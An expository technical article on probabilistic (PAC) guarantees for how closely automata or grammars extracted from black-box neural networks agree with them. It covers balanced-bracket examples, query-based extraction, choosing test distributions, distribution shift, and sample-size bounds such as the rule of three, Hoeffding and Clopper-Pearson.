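# Probabilistic guarantees on how closely an extracted model approximates a black-box neural network

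## What is compared, and why only a probabilistic answer is available

A neural network computes its answers from many numerical weights, and reading them reveals little about how the network will behave. One response is to build a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a finite automaton, that gives nearly the same answers. This simpler model is called the *extracted model*, or surrogate. The original is treated as a *black-box network*, meaning that its user can give it inputs and read its outputs but does not inspect its weights. Estimating how closely the two agree, including on inputs that nobody has tried, is a statistical problem. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which dates from the 1980s, gives a bound on how often they disagree and a stated chance that the bound is wrong.

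### A network that reads brackets

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained two recurrent networks to accept strings with balanced brackets and reject all others. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The alphabet had 28 symbols, the letters a to z and the two round brackets. The networks should accept (a(b)), for example, and reject (a)). Both reached 100% accuracy on about 44,600 training strings, with brackets nested up to eleven deep. Weiss and colleagues then extracted deterministic finite automata (DFAs) from the networks. A DFA is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. Every DFA produced during extraction handled brackets correctly only up to some fixed nesting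 depth.

A DFA for brackets nested up to depth two needs only four states. Three of them record how many brackets are open (none, one or two). The fourth is a trap, which the machine enters when a closing bracket has no partner or a third bracket opens, and which it never leaves. Letters don't change the state, and the machine accepts a string if it ends in the state for no open brackets. This machine is easy to understand, but it rejects ((())), which the network accepts. One 400-second extraction in the 2018 experiments got no further than depth two, and its DFA agreed with the network on 87.12% of the training strings.

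Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, want such a machine because people can understand it and software can verify it. DFAs suit verification because an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two of them accept the same strings, as Marzouk (2020) notes in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, and engineers already use them to check software. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives three reasons to extract the DFA from the network rather than learn it directly from the training data: finding the smallest DFA consistent with a fixed set of examples is NP-complete, recurrent networks often generalise better, and the data may not be available. A DFA learned from the data would also describe the data rather than the network, which may have learned something different.

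The 87.12% measures *fidelity*, which is agreement with the network, rather than accuracy, which is agreement with the truth. A model can have either one without the other. One of the bracket networks accepted an unbalanced string despite its perfect training score, so a DFA that rejected this string would classify it correctly but disagree with the network. In Mayr's 2019 experiments, one network misclassified 43% of 16,000 test strings, yet the automata that Mayr extracted from it, with 11 to 13 states, differed from the network on fewer than 5% of test strings. These automata are useful for finding out what the network does, but not for recovering the language it was supposed to learn.

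### Queries, inputs and the guarantee

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defined the two kinds of query that extraction relies on. A *membership query* runs the network once, on a single input, and returns its answer. An *equivalence query* checks whether a whole model agrees with the network on every input. If it doesn't, the reply must include a *counterexample*, an input on which the two disagree. The string ((())) is a counterexample to the four-state DFA. A network can't answer an equivalence query directly because it handles one input at a time, so in practice a tester draws inputs at random, makes a membership query for each and compares the answers with the model's.

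Drawing at random requires an *input distribution*, D, which fixes how likely each input is to come up. Write N(x) for the network's answer on input x and A(x) for the extracted model's. The *disagreement rate* is

d(A) = Pr[ N(x) ≠ A(x) ], with x drawn from D,

and fidelity is 1 − d(A). The rate belongs to the pair of models and to D together. If D picks a training string uniformly, the DFA that stopped at depth two has a disagreement rate of 12.88%. If D picks uniformly among all strings of six symbols, ((())) is the only balanced string that goes deeper than two. Provided the network judges such short strings correctly, the rate for the same DFA is then one in 28⁶, or about one in 482 million.

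Before drawing anything, the tester chooses two numbers. The *error bound* ε is the largest disagreement rate that the guarantee will allow. The *failure probability* δ is the chance, over the random sample, that the procedure issues a false guarantee. The PAC guarantee is the statement

Pr[ the procedure certifies a model A with d(A) > ε ] ≤ δ,

where the probability runs over the samples that the tester might have drawn. In the usual wording, with probability at least 1 − δ the disagreement rate is at most ε. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The quantity 1 − δ is the confidence, although many authors, among them Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, call δ itself the confidence parameter.

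ε and δ measure different things, even when a tester sets them to the same value. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, explained the idea with an urn that holds marbles of a known number of types. Someone takes a random handful, large enough that with probability above 99% the types missing from it make up less than 1% of the urn. One of these percentages counts marbles and the other counts handfuls. Valiant used a single parameter for both, and remarked that two would be more precise.

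Take ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 for the bracket network. The ε means that even if the guarantee is true, the model may still differ from the network on one input in a hundred. For a service that receives a million inputs a day from D, that could be 10,000 disagreements a day. The 5% covers a different risk, that the model is worse than ε allows but the test strings all happened to miss the places where it fails. Using the model for longer doesn't change this second risk, because the guarantee is already either true or false once the tester has drawn the sample and issued it.

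The guarantee puts a 1% bound on the disagreement rate, so a model with a rate of 0.9% satisfies it without being equal to the network. The 95% describes how the procedure performs over repeated samples. It is not a probability about a particular network and model, whose disagreement rate is a fixed, unknown number. The common report that "the network is 95% likely to equal the model" is therefore wrong about both the bound and the probability. Suppose that a laboratory tests 1,000 extracted models, all with disagreement rates above 1%. On average up to 50 of them may pass, and all of those certificates will be false, even though the procedure meets its guarantee. The share of certified models within the bound therefore need not be 95%, and calculating it would require knowing how many of the tested models were within the bound.

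### Why equality itself is out of reach

A proof that the network and the extracted model never disagree would be better, but queries alone cannot provide one. There are infinitely many bracket strings, and limiting their length helps little, because eleven levels of nesting take at least 22 symbols and there are about 7 × 10³¹ strings of exactly that length. The network's answers on the strings already tried do not logically constrain its answers on the others.

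Angluin made this observation precise. Suppose that the unknown rule accepts a single binary string of length n and rejects all others. An adversary can answer membership and equivalence queries so that each one eliminates at most one candidate, so exact identification takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. For fixed ε and δ, PAC identification of the same rule needs a number of random examples that grows only linearly with n, because it is allowed to miss the accepted string if D almost never produces it.

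Some networks have no equivalent DFA. A DFA can recognise a language only if the prefixes of strings fall into finitely many classes, where two prefixes share a class if every continuation puts both in the language or neither (the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk sets out). The language of balanced brackets fails this condition. Three closing brackets complete ((( but not ((((, and any two depths can be distinguished in the same way, so each depth needs its own state. A network that learned the bracket language perfectly would therefore disagree with every DFA on some string, and an extraction procedure that required equality would never stop.

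Real computers store numbers with finitely many bits, which weakens this argument in principle. A network whose state fits into a fixed number of bits has finitely many states, so it is itself a DFA. But that DFA is too large for this to matter in practice. One of the bracket networks carries 100 numbers from step to step, which at 32 bits each allow up to 2³²⁰⁰ states.

Reading the network's parameters would not give the tester a general method either. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent ReLU language model and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two give all strings the same weight. These language models give each string a weight, the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, instead of accepting or rejecting it. Probabilistic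 automata are finite-state machines that also assign weights to strings. The proof uses networks with one hidden layer, rational parameters of unlimited precision and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The proof uses the halting problem: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. A network of this class can simulate any program as it reads, with one neuron that stays at zero as long as the program runs. Marzouk and de la Higuera set the output so that, while this neuron is at zero, the network gives probability ½ to the letter a and ½ to the end of the string. A string of n a's then has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and an automaton with a single state can produce exactly these weights. The network and the automaton are equal if and only if the program never stops, so an algorithm that could check equality would solve the halting problem.

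Several consequences follow for the same class of networks:

- No algorithm computes a distance between network and automaton for all pairs, whichever distance metric one chooses, because a distance is zero exactly when the two are equal.
- No algorithm decides whether any string has a weight above a given threshold between 0 and 1. Marzouk and de la Higuera take this theorem from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. They conclude that no general procedure can tell whether the strings that pass the threshold include any from a set described by a DFA, which is the form that many safety checks would take.
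- For strings up to a length m, equality is decidable but EXP-hard. The proof assumes that the input gives m in binary, so that a short description can name an enormous length.

But for *consistent* models, whose weights are non-negative and sum to one, Marzouk and de la Higuera show that an algorithm can decide whether some string's weights in the two models differ by more than c, for any computable activation function. The algorithm adds up weights string by string until the strings counted hold at least 1 − c of the total weight in each model. No remaining string can then have enough weight in either model to produce such a gap. With a limit on string length, the problem is NP-hard, even for networks whose numbers take two bits each. This hardness result has limited relevance to extraction, because the network in the proof has no memory and only two hidden neurons, and the difficulty comes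 entirely from the automaton, which encodes a logical formula in many parallel paths. The proof does not show that the problem is hard for a small deterministic automaton.

The bracket networks accept or reject strings. For that case, the 2020 paper lists as open whether an algorithm can decide if a DFA accepts exactly the strings that a language model puts above a threshold. For the general ReLU class, the threshold theorem seems to settle most of this question. An algorithm that worked for every DFA would work for the DFA that rejects everything, and so would determine whether any string passes the threshold, which the theorem rules out. Networks with sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent activations also remained open. The undecidability results rule out an algorithm that works for every network and DFA, and their proofs use networks built by hand to run programs. A particular trained network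 may still be easy to compare with a particular DFA.

They do not rule out approximation. A tester who can compute D could try strings in order until they covered 99.9% of its probability, which would give the disagreement rate to within 0.1 percentage points. For uniformly random strings of 22 symbols, this means running the network on nearly all 7 × 10³¹ of them. Random sampling instead needs a number of queries that depends on ε and δ, not on how many strings exist, but its guarantee can fail with probability up to δ.

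### From Valiant to neural networks

In 1984, Valiant asked which classes of rules a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps without anyone programming them. His learner can draw random positive examples and can ask an oracle to classify any case, which is in effect a membership query. Valiant required the guarantee to hold for any distribution of examples, as PAC guarantees still do.

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, introduced L\*, an algorithm that learns a DFA from membership and equivalence queries. Mayr credits the same paper with using random sampling when nobody can answer an equivalence query. A year later, Angluin stated more generally that any method that learns exactly from equivalence queries becomes a PAC method if a large enough random sample replaces each query. Angluin also pointed to a precedent, a 1976 method by Knobe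 and Knobe that tested candidate grammars on random strings.

Mayr and Yovine applied this to neural networks in 2018. In their method, the network answers the membership queries and a random sample replaces the equivalence query, so it does not depend on the network's architecture. Weiss and colleagues ran L\* on recurrent networks in the same year, but looked for counterexamples by dividing up the network's internal states, which requires access to those states. They warned that their procedure could finish without the DFA being equivalent to the network, and left a guarantee to future work. Mayr and colleagues used the sampling approach to check properties of networks in 2021, and Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, applied it to networks trained on regular languages and on context-free languages, the family that includes balanced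 brackets.

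## Choosing the inputs on which closeness is measured

A PAC guarantee holds only for the distribution D from which the tester drew the inputs. For example, a network might perfectly classify strings of round brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and D might be uniform over the strings of length 20. Of these 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings, 16,796 (about 1.6%) are balanced. A model that rejects every string therefore disagrees with the network on only 1.6% of inputs. It meets an error bound of ε = 0.05, even though it has a single state and its output doesn't depend on the input.

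Varying the string length doesn't fix the test. If D first picks a length from 1 to 20 and then picks each bracket with a fair coin, 3.3% of the draws are balanced, and more than a third of those are the string "()". The model that rejects everything therefore still meets the bound, but it disagrees with the network on every draw if D picks only balanced strings.

*TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest held in spring 2023. In its first track, entrants received eleven networks that accept or reject strings, together with the validation data from their training, and submitted simpler models. The organisers scored these on hidden test strings against the network's own answers, so the scores measure fidelity. On network 9, two entries had error rates of 0.0726 and 0.9274, which add up to exactly 1, as they would if one entry always accepted and the other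 always rejected. On network 10, two entries tied at 6.8%, probably because both gave a constant answer, while a DFA with about 18,300 states disagreed with the network on 5.2% of the strings. Despite its fidelity of 94.8%, the DFA removed less than a quarter of the errors made by what was apparently a constant answer.

### Ways of drawing strings

Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, who extracted the DFA for network 10, tried several versions of D in *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (2023). In one, they picked a length uniformly between a minimum and a maximum, and then picked each symbol uniformly. In another, they took the length from the validation data and again picked the symbols uniformly. They also tried the full set of prefixes up to a given length. For networks 2 to 7 they fixed the length at 22. With ε = δ = 0.01, all six extractions passed the test, and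 the DFAs, with 2 to 10 states, disagreed with their networks on at most 0.001% of the organisers' strings. The PAC guarantee covers only strings of exactly 22 symbols, and the low error on the organisers' data is separate evidence of closeness.

Uniform sampling is reproducible and needs no data or knowledge of what the network is for, but most random strings are noise. With the letters and brackets that Weiss and colleagues used, only about 3 in 100,000 random strings of length 20 are balanced and nest deeper than two levels, so the DFA that stopped at depth two would still look almost perfect. Yet testers should check deeper nesting because, as Yellin and Weiss (2021) note in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, recurrent networks become less accurate as nesting deepens and matching brackets move apart.

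Setting a maximum length also excludes every longer string from the guarantee. *Improved Randomized Approximation of Hard Universality and Emptiness Problems* (2024) describes an alternative, the Dirichlet distribution, which gives length ℓ a probability proportional to (ℓ + 1)⁻ᵗ for some t above 1. With t = 2, about 3% of strings have 20 or more symbols and 0.6% have 100 or more. A sampler that tosses a fair coin before each symbol to decide whether to stop reaches length 20 only about once in a million draws. However, 61% of the Dirichlet draws are the empty string, unless the tester uses the version with a minimum length.

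Copying string lengths from validation data makes D match real inputs in length, but the symbols remain random. Mayr and colleagues got better results this way on networks 9, 10 and 11, though none of those extractions passed the PAC test. The random symbols matter for a network such as number 11, which was trained to tell enzymes from other proteins, because a random string of the right length is not a protein. On network 8, which had the same task, every method they tried failed, and they submitted a model that always outputs False. Its output differed from the network's on 32.7% of the hidden strings.

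A Markov chain can generate strings with more structure than uniform sampling does. It moves at random among finitely many states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a symbol at each move. Uniform sampling is the special case with one state (*Approximate Learning of Limit-Average Automata*, 2019). In *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) could not sample uniformly because their networks read sequences of numbers, such as share prices, and no uniform distribution over all rational numbers exists. For each of 18 benchmark languages, they built a chain that follows the rules of the language but can also break them, and collected 50,000 accepted and 50,000 rejected sequences of up to 50 numbers. Building such a chain requires knowing the language that the network was meant to learn, and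 someone auditing another party's network may not know it.

The remaining choice is real usage data. Hong and colleagues argue that agreement on typical inputs is what matters in practice, and a tester can draw such inputs at random from a log of recent usage without any formula for D. The bound ε then limits the share of users' inputs on which the two models differ, as long as usage stays the same. The tester should split the log, using one part to find counterexamples and the other to check the finished model. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), who won TAYSIR, added the validation sequences to the test cases in their equivalence queries. This is a good way to find counterexamples, but a sequence already used to correct the model isn't fresh evidence that the model is right.

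Realistic data can also cover a narrow range of inputs. For network 6, Muškardin and colleagues extracted an 18-state DFA that disagreed with the network on 0.002% of the organisers' strings, while the two-state DFA from Mayr and colleagues disagreed on 0.001%. The two models are therefore almost equally close to the network on that distribution. Yet stronger testing found many counterexamples to the 18-state model, and correcting it to handle them made it substantially larger.

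### Separate bounds for accepted and rejected inputs

The remedy for the model that rejects everything is to bound two rates instead of one. Let d₊ be the probability that the extracted model rejects an input, given that the network accepts it, and d₋ the probability that the model accepts an input, given that the network rejects it. If the network accepts a share p of the inputs from D, then

d = p·d₊ + (1 − p)·d₋.

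The model that rejects everything has d₊ = 1 and d₋ = 0, so d equals p, which is 1.6% for brackets of length 20. The model is wrong on every accepted string, but d is small because those strings have so little weight.

Hong and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for the stability of an extracted model under small changes to the input, and the same argument works for disagreement. Suppose that the sample contains m₊ inputs that the network accepts and m₋ that it rejects, and that the model agrees with the network on all of them. A model with a rate of θ on accepted inputs would get through m₊ independent ones with probability (1 − θ) to the power m₊. Setting this equal to δ/2, and doing the same for rejected inputs, gives

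d₊ ≤ 1 − (δ/2)^(1/m₊) and d₋ ≤ 1 − (δ/2)^(1/m₋).

Each bound fails with probability at most δ/2, so both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Ten thousand random bracket strings of length 20 contain about 160 balanced ones. With δ = 0.05 and no disagreements, the bounds are 2.3% for accepted strings and 0.04% for rejected ones. The bound for accepted strings is about sixty times larger because the sample contains so few balanced strings.

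More draws from D would narrow the gap, at about 62 draws for each balanced string. If a DFA for the intended language is available, the tester can generate accepted strings directly. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) gives a procedure:

1. Remove the states of the DFA from which no accepted string can follow.
2. At each remaining state, give equal probability to every outgoing transition and, if the state is an accepting one, to stopping there.
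3. Pick a length uniformly among those in the chosen range for which the DFA accepts some string.
4. Draw a string from the resulting random process, conditional on that length.

This can always be run on the extracted DFA, where it finds strings that the model accepts and the network rejects. It can't find strings that the model wrongly rejects, and it produces no strings at all if the model rejects everything. Finding wrongly rejected strings requires candidates from elsewhere, such as the intended language or real data, and a membership query to confirm that the network accepts each one. The bound on d₊ then applies to the distribution of those candidates.

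A simpler option is to mix accepted and rejected inputs in equal parts. Weiss and colleagues did this in 2018 by sampling many strings of each length and keeping a one-to-one ratio of accepted to rejected strings where possible. On an equal mixture, the model that rejects everything has a disagreement rate of 50%. The overall disagreement rate is the average of d₊ and d₋, so if it is at most ε, each of them is at most 2ε.

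### A correct grammar for a network that accepts unbalanced strings

Separate bounds can't help with inputs that are never passed to the network. Molinolo De Ferrari (2024), in *Exploring Attention Patterns and Neural Activations in Transformer Architectures for Sequence Classification*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to tell balanced from unbalanced bracket strings. The version in which each position can use both earlier and later symbols reached perfect accuracy. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extracted from it exactly the two-rule grammar of balanced brackets. But when they passed ill-formed inputs to the network as well, it accepted 9,535 of 12,001.

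The starting point was a method that *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021) introduced for recurrent networks. The method represents a bracket string as a tree in which each opening bracket has two branches. The left branch holds the contents of the pair, and the right branch holds the matching closing bracket, with whatever follows the pair beneath it. Trees of this shape correspond one to one to balanced strings. The learner builds a tree automaton, a finite-state machine that reads trees, then converts it into a grammar.

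While it works, the learner also builds trees of other shapes, such as an opening bracket with nothing on its right. Reading the labels from top to bottom and left to right still yields a string, such as the unbalanced ((). The original method has a gate that sends a tree to the network only if the tree has the proper shape, and returns "reject" for every other tree.

The gate does no harm for some trees. A misshapen tree may read as (()), but the proper tree for (()) already records the network's answer on that string. No proper tree reads as ((), so the network is never run on that string. The gate is safe if the network rejects all unbalanced strings, but whether it does is part of what a tester would want to find out. The gate also changes the guarantee, because the equivalence test compares the automaton with the gated answers. Passing the test therefore bounds the automaton's disagreement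 with the gated network rather than the original network.

da Silva and Yovine first added a detector. For each tree that reads as an unbalanced string, it makes one extra query to the network and records the answer, while the learner still receives "reject". They call each such query a probe, and a probe that the network accepts a witness. Their *hybrid policy* then passes the network's real answer to the learner on unbalanced strings. It keeps the forced "reject" only for misshapen trees that read as balanced strings, because removing the gate there too would fill the learner's table with duplicates. The new answers gave the learner more behaviour to describe, so it asked many more questions. On the transformer, the number of membership queries rose from 136 to 13,594.

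| Target | Witnesses / probes, gated | Witnesses / probes, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 15 languages of well-formed strings only | 0 / 24,228 | 0 / 24,228 |
| Balanced strings, alone or after one stray closing bracket | 134 / 708 | 1,777 / 8,576 |
| All strings | 684 / 684 | 33,478 / 33,478 |
| The bracket transformer | 33 / 78 | 9,535 / 12,001 |

The first three rows are checks on targets with known behaviour, and their counts are as expected. In the second row, every witness had too many closing brackets. The transformer erred in both directions, with 4,464 witnesses that had too many closing brackets and 5,071 that had too many opening ones. Its tree automaton grew from 2 states under the gate to 53 under the hybrid policy, and its grammar grew from 2 rules to 259, most of them unreachable or duplicated. The two grammars gave the same answers on the well-formed trees in a comparison sample.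 Neither can represent the witnesses, because a grammar of this type generates only well-formed strings. The two-rule grammar is correct on balanced strings but does not describe how the network treats unbalanced ones.

The 79% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of unbalanced strings that the transformer accepts, and the gated run on the same network gives 42%. The learner chooses its trees based on earlier answers, whereas a PAC bound requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, a condition that *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) sets out for program testing. Different trees can also read as the same string, so the 9,535 witnesses may include repeats. For these reasons, da Silva and Yovine use the detector to collect witnesses, not to estimate a rate. They write that an estimate would require a separate sampler that draws such trees from a fixed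 distribution, whatever the learner is doing. A single witness still proves that the network accepts something other than balanced strings, but a run without witnesses would prove much less.

Da Silva and Yovine assume that the equivalence test, whose sample grows from one query to the next, samples trees uniformly. They can't sample strings because under the hybrid policy an unbalanced string doesn't determine a single tree. There are infinitely many trees, so a uniform draw needs a limit on depth, and it brings back the imbalance in a more severe form. With one type of bracket there are 33,673 trees of at most five levels, and only 7 of them have the shape that encodes a balanced string. An automaton that rejects every tree would therefore disagree with the gated answers on at most 0.02% of these trees. A uniform sample of 200 would contain a properly shaped tree only about 4% of the time,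 so the agreement between the two grammars is weak evidence unless the sampler favoured those shapes. Sampling trees uniformly also gives strings unequal weight. Five trees read as ((( and only one reads as ))), so the first string gets five times the weight of the second.

### When the inputs in use differ from those in the test

Users rarely send inputs from exactly the distribution D that the tester chose. Part of the guarantee still holds if the distribution in use, D′, is close enough to D, and there are two useful ways to measure how close they are. The guarantee is that B, the set of inputs on which the network and the model disagree, has probability at most ε under D.

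Suppose first that no input is more than κ times as likely under D′ as under D. Adding up over the inputs in B gives

D′(B) = Σ D′(x) ≤ κ · Σ D(x) = κ · D(B) ≤ κε.

Suppose a tester certified ε = 0.01 on strings with lengths drawn uniformly from 1 to 20, but users send only strings of 11 to 20 symbols, with lengths and symbols still uniform. Each of these strings is now twice as likely as it was in testing, so κ is 2 and the new bound is 2%.

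The other measure is the *total variation distance*, which *A faster FPRAS for #NFA* (2023) also uses, in work on counting the strings that an automaton accepts. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of inputs. Since B is such a set,

D′(B) ≤ D(B) + TV(D, D′) ≤ ε + TV(D, D′).

If 2% of the users' inputs are longer than 20 symbols and the rest follow D, no finite κ exists, because those longer strings had probability zero in the test. But the total variation distance is only 0.02, so the bound becomes 3%. In the earlier example the distance is 0.5, which would give a useless bound of 51%. The factor κ is therefore better suited to cases where users send the inputs that the test covered in different proportions, and total variation to cases where a small share of their inputs were not covered. δ stays the same in both cases, because the new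 bound holds whenever the original one does.

The bracket example shows how large κ can be. If the test draws uniformly from all strings of length 20 and users send only balanced ones, κ is about 62, and a certificate with ε = 0.05 implies nothing about the error on balanced strings. To guarantee at most 5% error on those strings using κ, the tester would have to certify ε = 0.0008. If the test instead draws equally from accepted and rejected inputs, κ is at most 2 however the proportions change in use, provided that the inputs within each group keep their distribution.

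The total variation inequality can also show that two distributions are far apart. In 2023, the 18,300-state DFA for network 10 disagreed with the network on 18.2% of the validation strings but only 5.2% of the hidden ones. Sampling error aside, the two sources of strings must differ by at least 0.13 in total variation. Measuring κ or the distance directly is usually impractical for long strings, because almost every string in a sample occurs only once. Unless a tester has an independent reason to believe in a particular value, such as knowing that only the lengths have changed, it is safer to draw a fresh sample from D′ and test again.

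## Testing one finished model: how many samples for how strong a claim

Suppose that extraction has produced a single, final model A and the tester has chosen D. The number of random inputs needed to test A then depends on ε, δ and how many disagreements the tester will tolerate.

### A test that allows no disagreements

The simplest test draws m independent inputs and certifies A only if the network and A agree on all of them. Mayr and colleagues used it in 2021 as their equivalence test. As in the separate bounds for accepted and rejected inputs, a model with disagreement rate d passes with probability (1 − d)^m. If d > ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^m. The procedure issues a false guarantee only when such a model passes, so the guarantee holds if

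(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ.

Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), any m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε is large enough. This bound depends only on ε and δ, not on the size of the network or the number of states in A.

The derivation depends on A being fixed before the tester draws the sample. A model that stores the network's answers on 300 strings and rejects every other string agrees with the network on those 300 however badly it does elsewhere, so (1 − d)^m doesn't describe its chance of passing a test on them. For the same reason, the tester needs a fresh sample after each correction to the model. Guarantees based on the training sample exist, but they have to account for all the models the learner could have produced.

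Fresh samples must also be independent draws from D. If D often produces the same short string, the tester must count every repeat as a separate draw, because removing duplicates would give rare strings more weight than they have under D.

The formula can also be solved for ε. A tester who has drawn m inputs and seen no disagreement can certify ε = ln(1/δ)/m. For δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 2.996, which gives the *rule of three*, a 95% upper bound of about 3/m on the disagreement rate. Three hundred agreements give a bound of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The tester has to fix m and δ in advance but can calculate ε afterwards.

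| ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.0005 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 47 | 77 | 139 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 93 | 153 | 277 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 461 | 761 | 1,382 |
| 0.001 | 2,996 | 4,606 | 7,601 | 13,816 |
| 0.0001 | 29,958 | 46,052 | 76,010 | 138,156 |

Each entry is the number of samples that must all show agreement. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the test takes 300. Making δ a hundred times smaller raises this to 761, while making ε only ten times smaller raises it to 2,996. Reducing δ therefore takes far fewer extra samples than reducing ε, and a tester who can make 761 queries at ε = 0.01 has little reason to accept a 5% chance of a false certificate. Very small error bounds quickly become impractical. For a service that receives a million inputs a day, guaranteeing an average of at most one disagreement a day requires ε = 0.000001, which takes about three million queries at δ =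 0.05.

Every black-box test needs roughly this many samples. One network might agree with A everywhere, while another disagrees with A only on a set B whose probability is just above ε. A random sample of m inputs misses B with probability close to (1 − ε)^m, and when it does, both networks give identical answers. A test that certifies A for the first network must then also certify it for the second, where the certificate is false. To keep the probability of this below δ, the tester needs at least ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − ε)) samples. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that is 299, one fewer than the simple formula gives.

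Choosing inputs deliberately doesn't help a tester who knows nothing about where B lies. If D is uniform over a very large set of inputs and B is a random 1% of them, any input the tester picks has about a 1% chance of being in B, just as a random draw does.

### Allowing some disagreements

The zero-disagreement test rejects many good models. With ε = 0.01 and 299 samples, a model whose true disagreement rate is 0.2%, five times lower than the bound, passes only 55% of the time. To pass with probability 95%, a model needs a rate of about 0.017%, 58 times lower than the bound. The failure probability δ limits only false certificates, so it doesn't cover these rejections.

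A more tolerant test counts the disagreements, K, and works from the observed rate K/m. The true rate may be higher than the observed one, so the tester adds a margin γ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the risk that the margin is too small:

Pr[ d ≥ K/m + γ ] ≤ e^(−2mγ²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives m = ln(1/δ)/(2γ²). Okamoto proved this inequality for proportions in 1959, and some papers name it after him, including *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024). A fidelity guarantee needs only this one-sided version, because a true rate lower than the estimate is not a problem. Bounding the error in both directions requires splitting δ between them, which changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ).

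The number of samples needed is now proportional to 1/γ² because the random error of an average falls as one over the square root of the sample size. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many samples. For γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 14,979 samples. If the tester sees no disagreements, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a disagreement rate of at most 1%. The zero-disagreement test gives the same guarantee with 300 samples.

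This large gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible rate, including 50%, where an observed proportion varies most. When the true rate is near zero the proportion varies much less. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson introduced, takes this into account. It asks how large the disagreement rate could be before a count as low as K became too unlikely. Formally, the upper bound is the rate θ that solves

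Pr[ K or fewer disagreements in m draws, if the rate is θ ] = δ.

For K = 0, the left-hand side is (1 − θ)^m, so the zero-disagreement test is a special case. For larger K, θ has no simple formula, but standard software can compute it as the (1 − δ)-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters K + 1 and m − K.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs, finds 5 disagreements and wants 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln 20/2,000) = 0.0387, so the certified bound on the disagreement rate is 0.5% + 3.87%, or about 4.4%. The exact bound is the rate at which a model would produce five or fewer disagreements 5% of the time. That probability is 6.6% at a rate of 1% and 3.7% at a rate of 1.1%, so the exact bound is about 1.05%. To certify the same bound with Hoeffding's inequality at the same observed rate, the tester would need about 50,000 samples.

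For counts of disagreements, the exact bound is never worse than Hoeffding's. If θ equals the observed rate plus Hoeffding's margin, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that K or fewer disagreements have probability at most δ, so the exact bound is at most θ. The advantage is smallest for rates near 50%, but still considerable. Budde and colleagues calculate that estimating a proportion to within one percentage point in both directions with 95% confidence takes 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's bound and at most 9,701 with the Clopper–Pearson interval. They recommend against using Hoeffding's bound to estimate probabilities at all.

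It is still useful because a tester can work out a sample size from it by hand before knowing anything about K. It also covers averages of any bounded quantity, such as the size of the difference between two numerical outputs, where the binomial distribution doesn't apply. The draws must be independent but can come from different distributions, which suits a test that takes a fixed number of inputs from each of several groups.

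The textbook normal approximation is not a safe substitute for either bound. Its margin is a multiple of √(K/m · (1 − K/m)/m), which is zero when K is zero, so a single agreeing input would be enough to conclude that the two models are identical. Budde and colleagues also reject the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals, which many statisticians prefer to the textbook one, because their stated confidence holds only on average over all possible rates, and for some rates they fail too often. Unsound methods are common even in specialist software. Of the eight statistical model checkers (programs that estimate probabilities in a system by simulating it many times) that handled a fixed number of samples in the 2024 survey, three used an unsound method by default.

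With the exact bound, a tester can choose in advance how many disagreements to tolerate. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the test needs at least 299 samples to allow no disagreements, 473 to allow up to one, and 628 to allow up to two. The model with a true disagreement rate of 0.2%, which passed the 299-sample test 55% of the time, passes the 628-sample test 87% of the time. Passing either test supports the same claim, but the extra queries make a good model less likely to fail.

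### Stopping early

A tester can always stop early to reject a model. In the zero-disagreement test, a model fails at the first disagreement, which takes ten draws on average if the disagreement rate is 10%. Rejecting a model never produces a false certificate, so it uses up none of δ.

Stopping early to certify a model can raise the probability of wrongly certifying it above δ. Suppose a tester draws 299 inputs for a test that allows no disagreements, and finds one. The tester then continues to 473 inputs, where one disagreement is acceptable, and to 628 if a second turns up. Each test on its own has at most a 5% probability of wrongly certifying a model. But a model with a disagreement rate just above 1% passes the first with probability 5.0%, fails it and passes the second with probability 2.6%, and fails both and passes the third with probability 1.8%. Altogether, the tester certifies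 the model 9.3% of the time, nearly twice δ.

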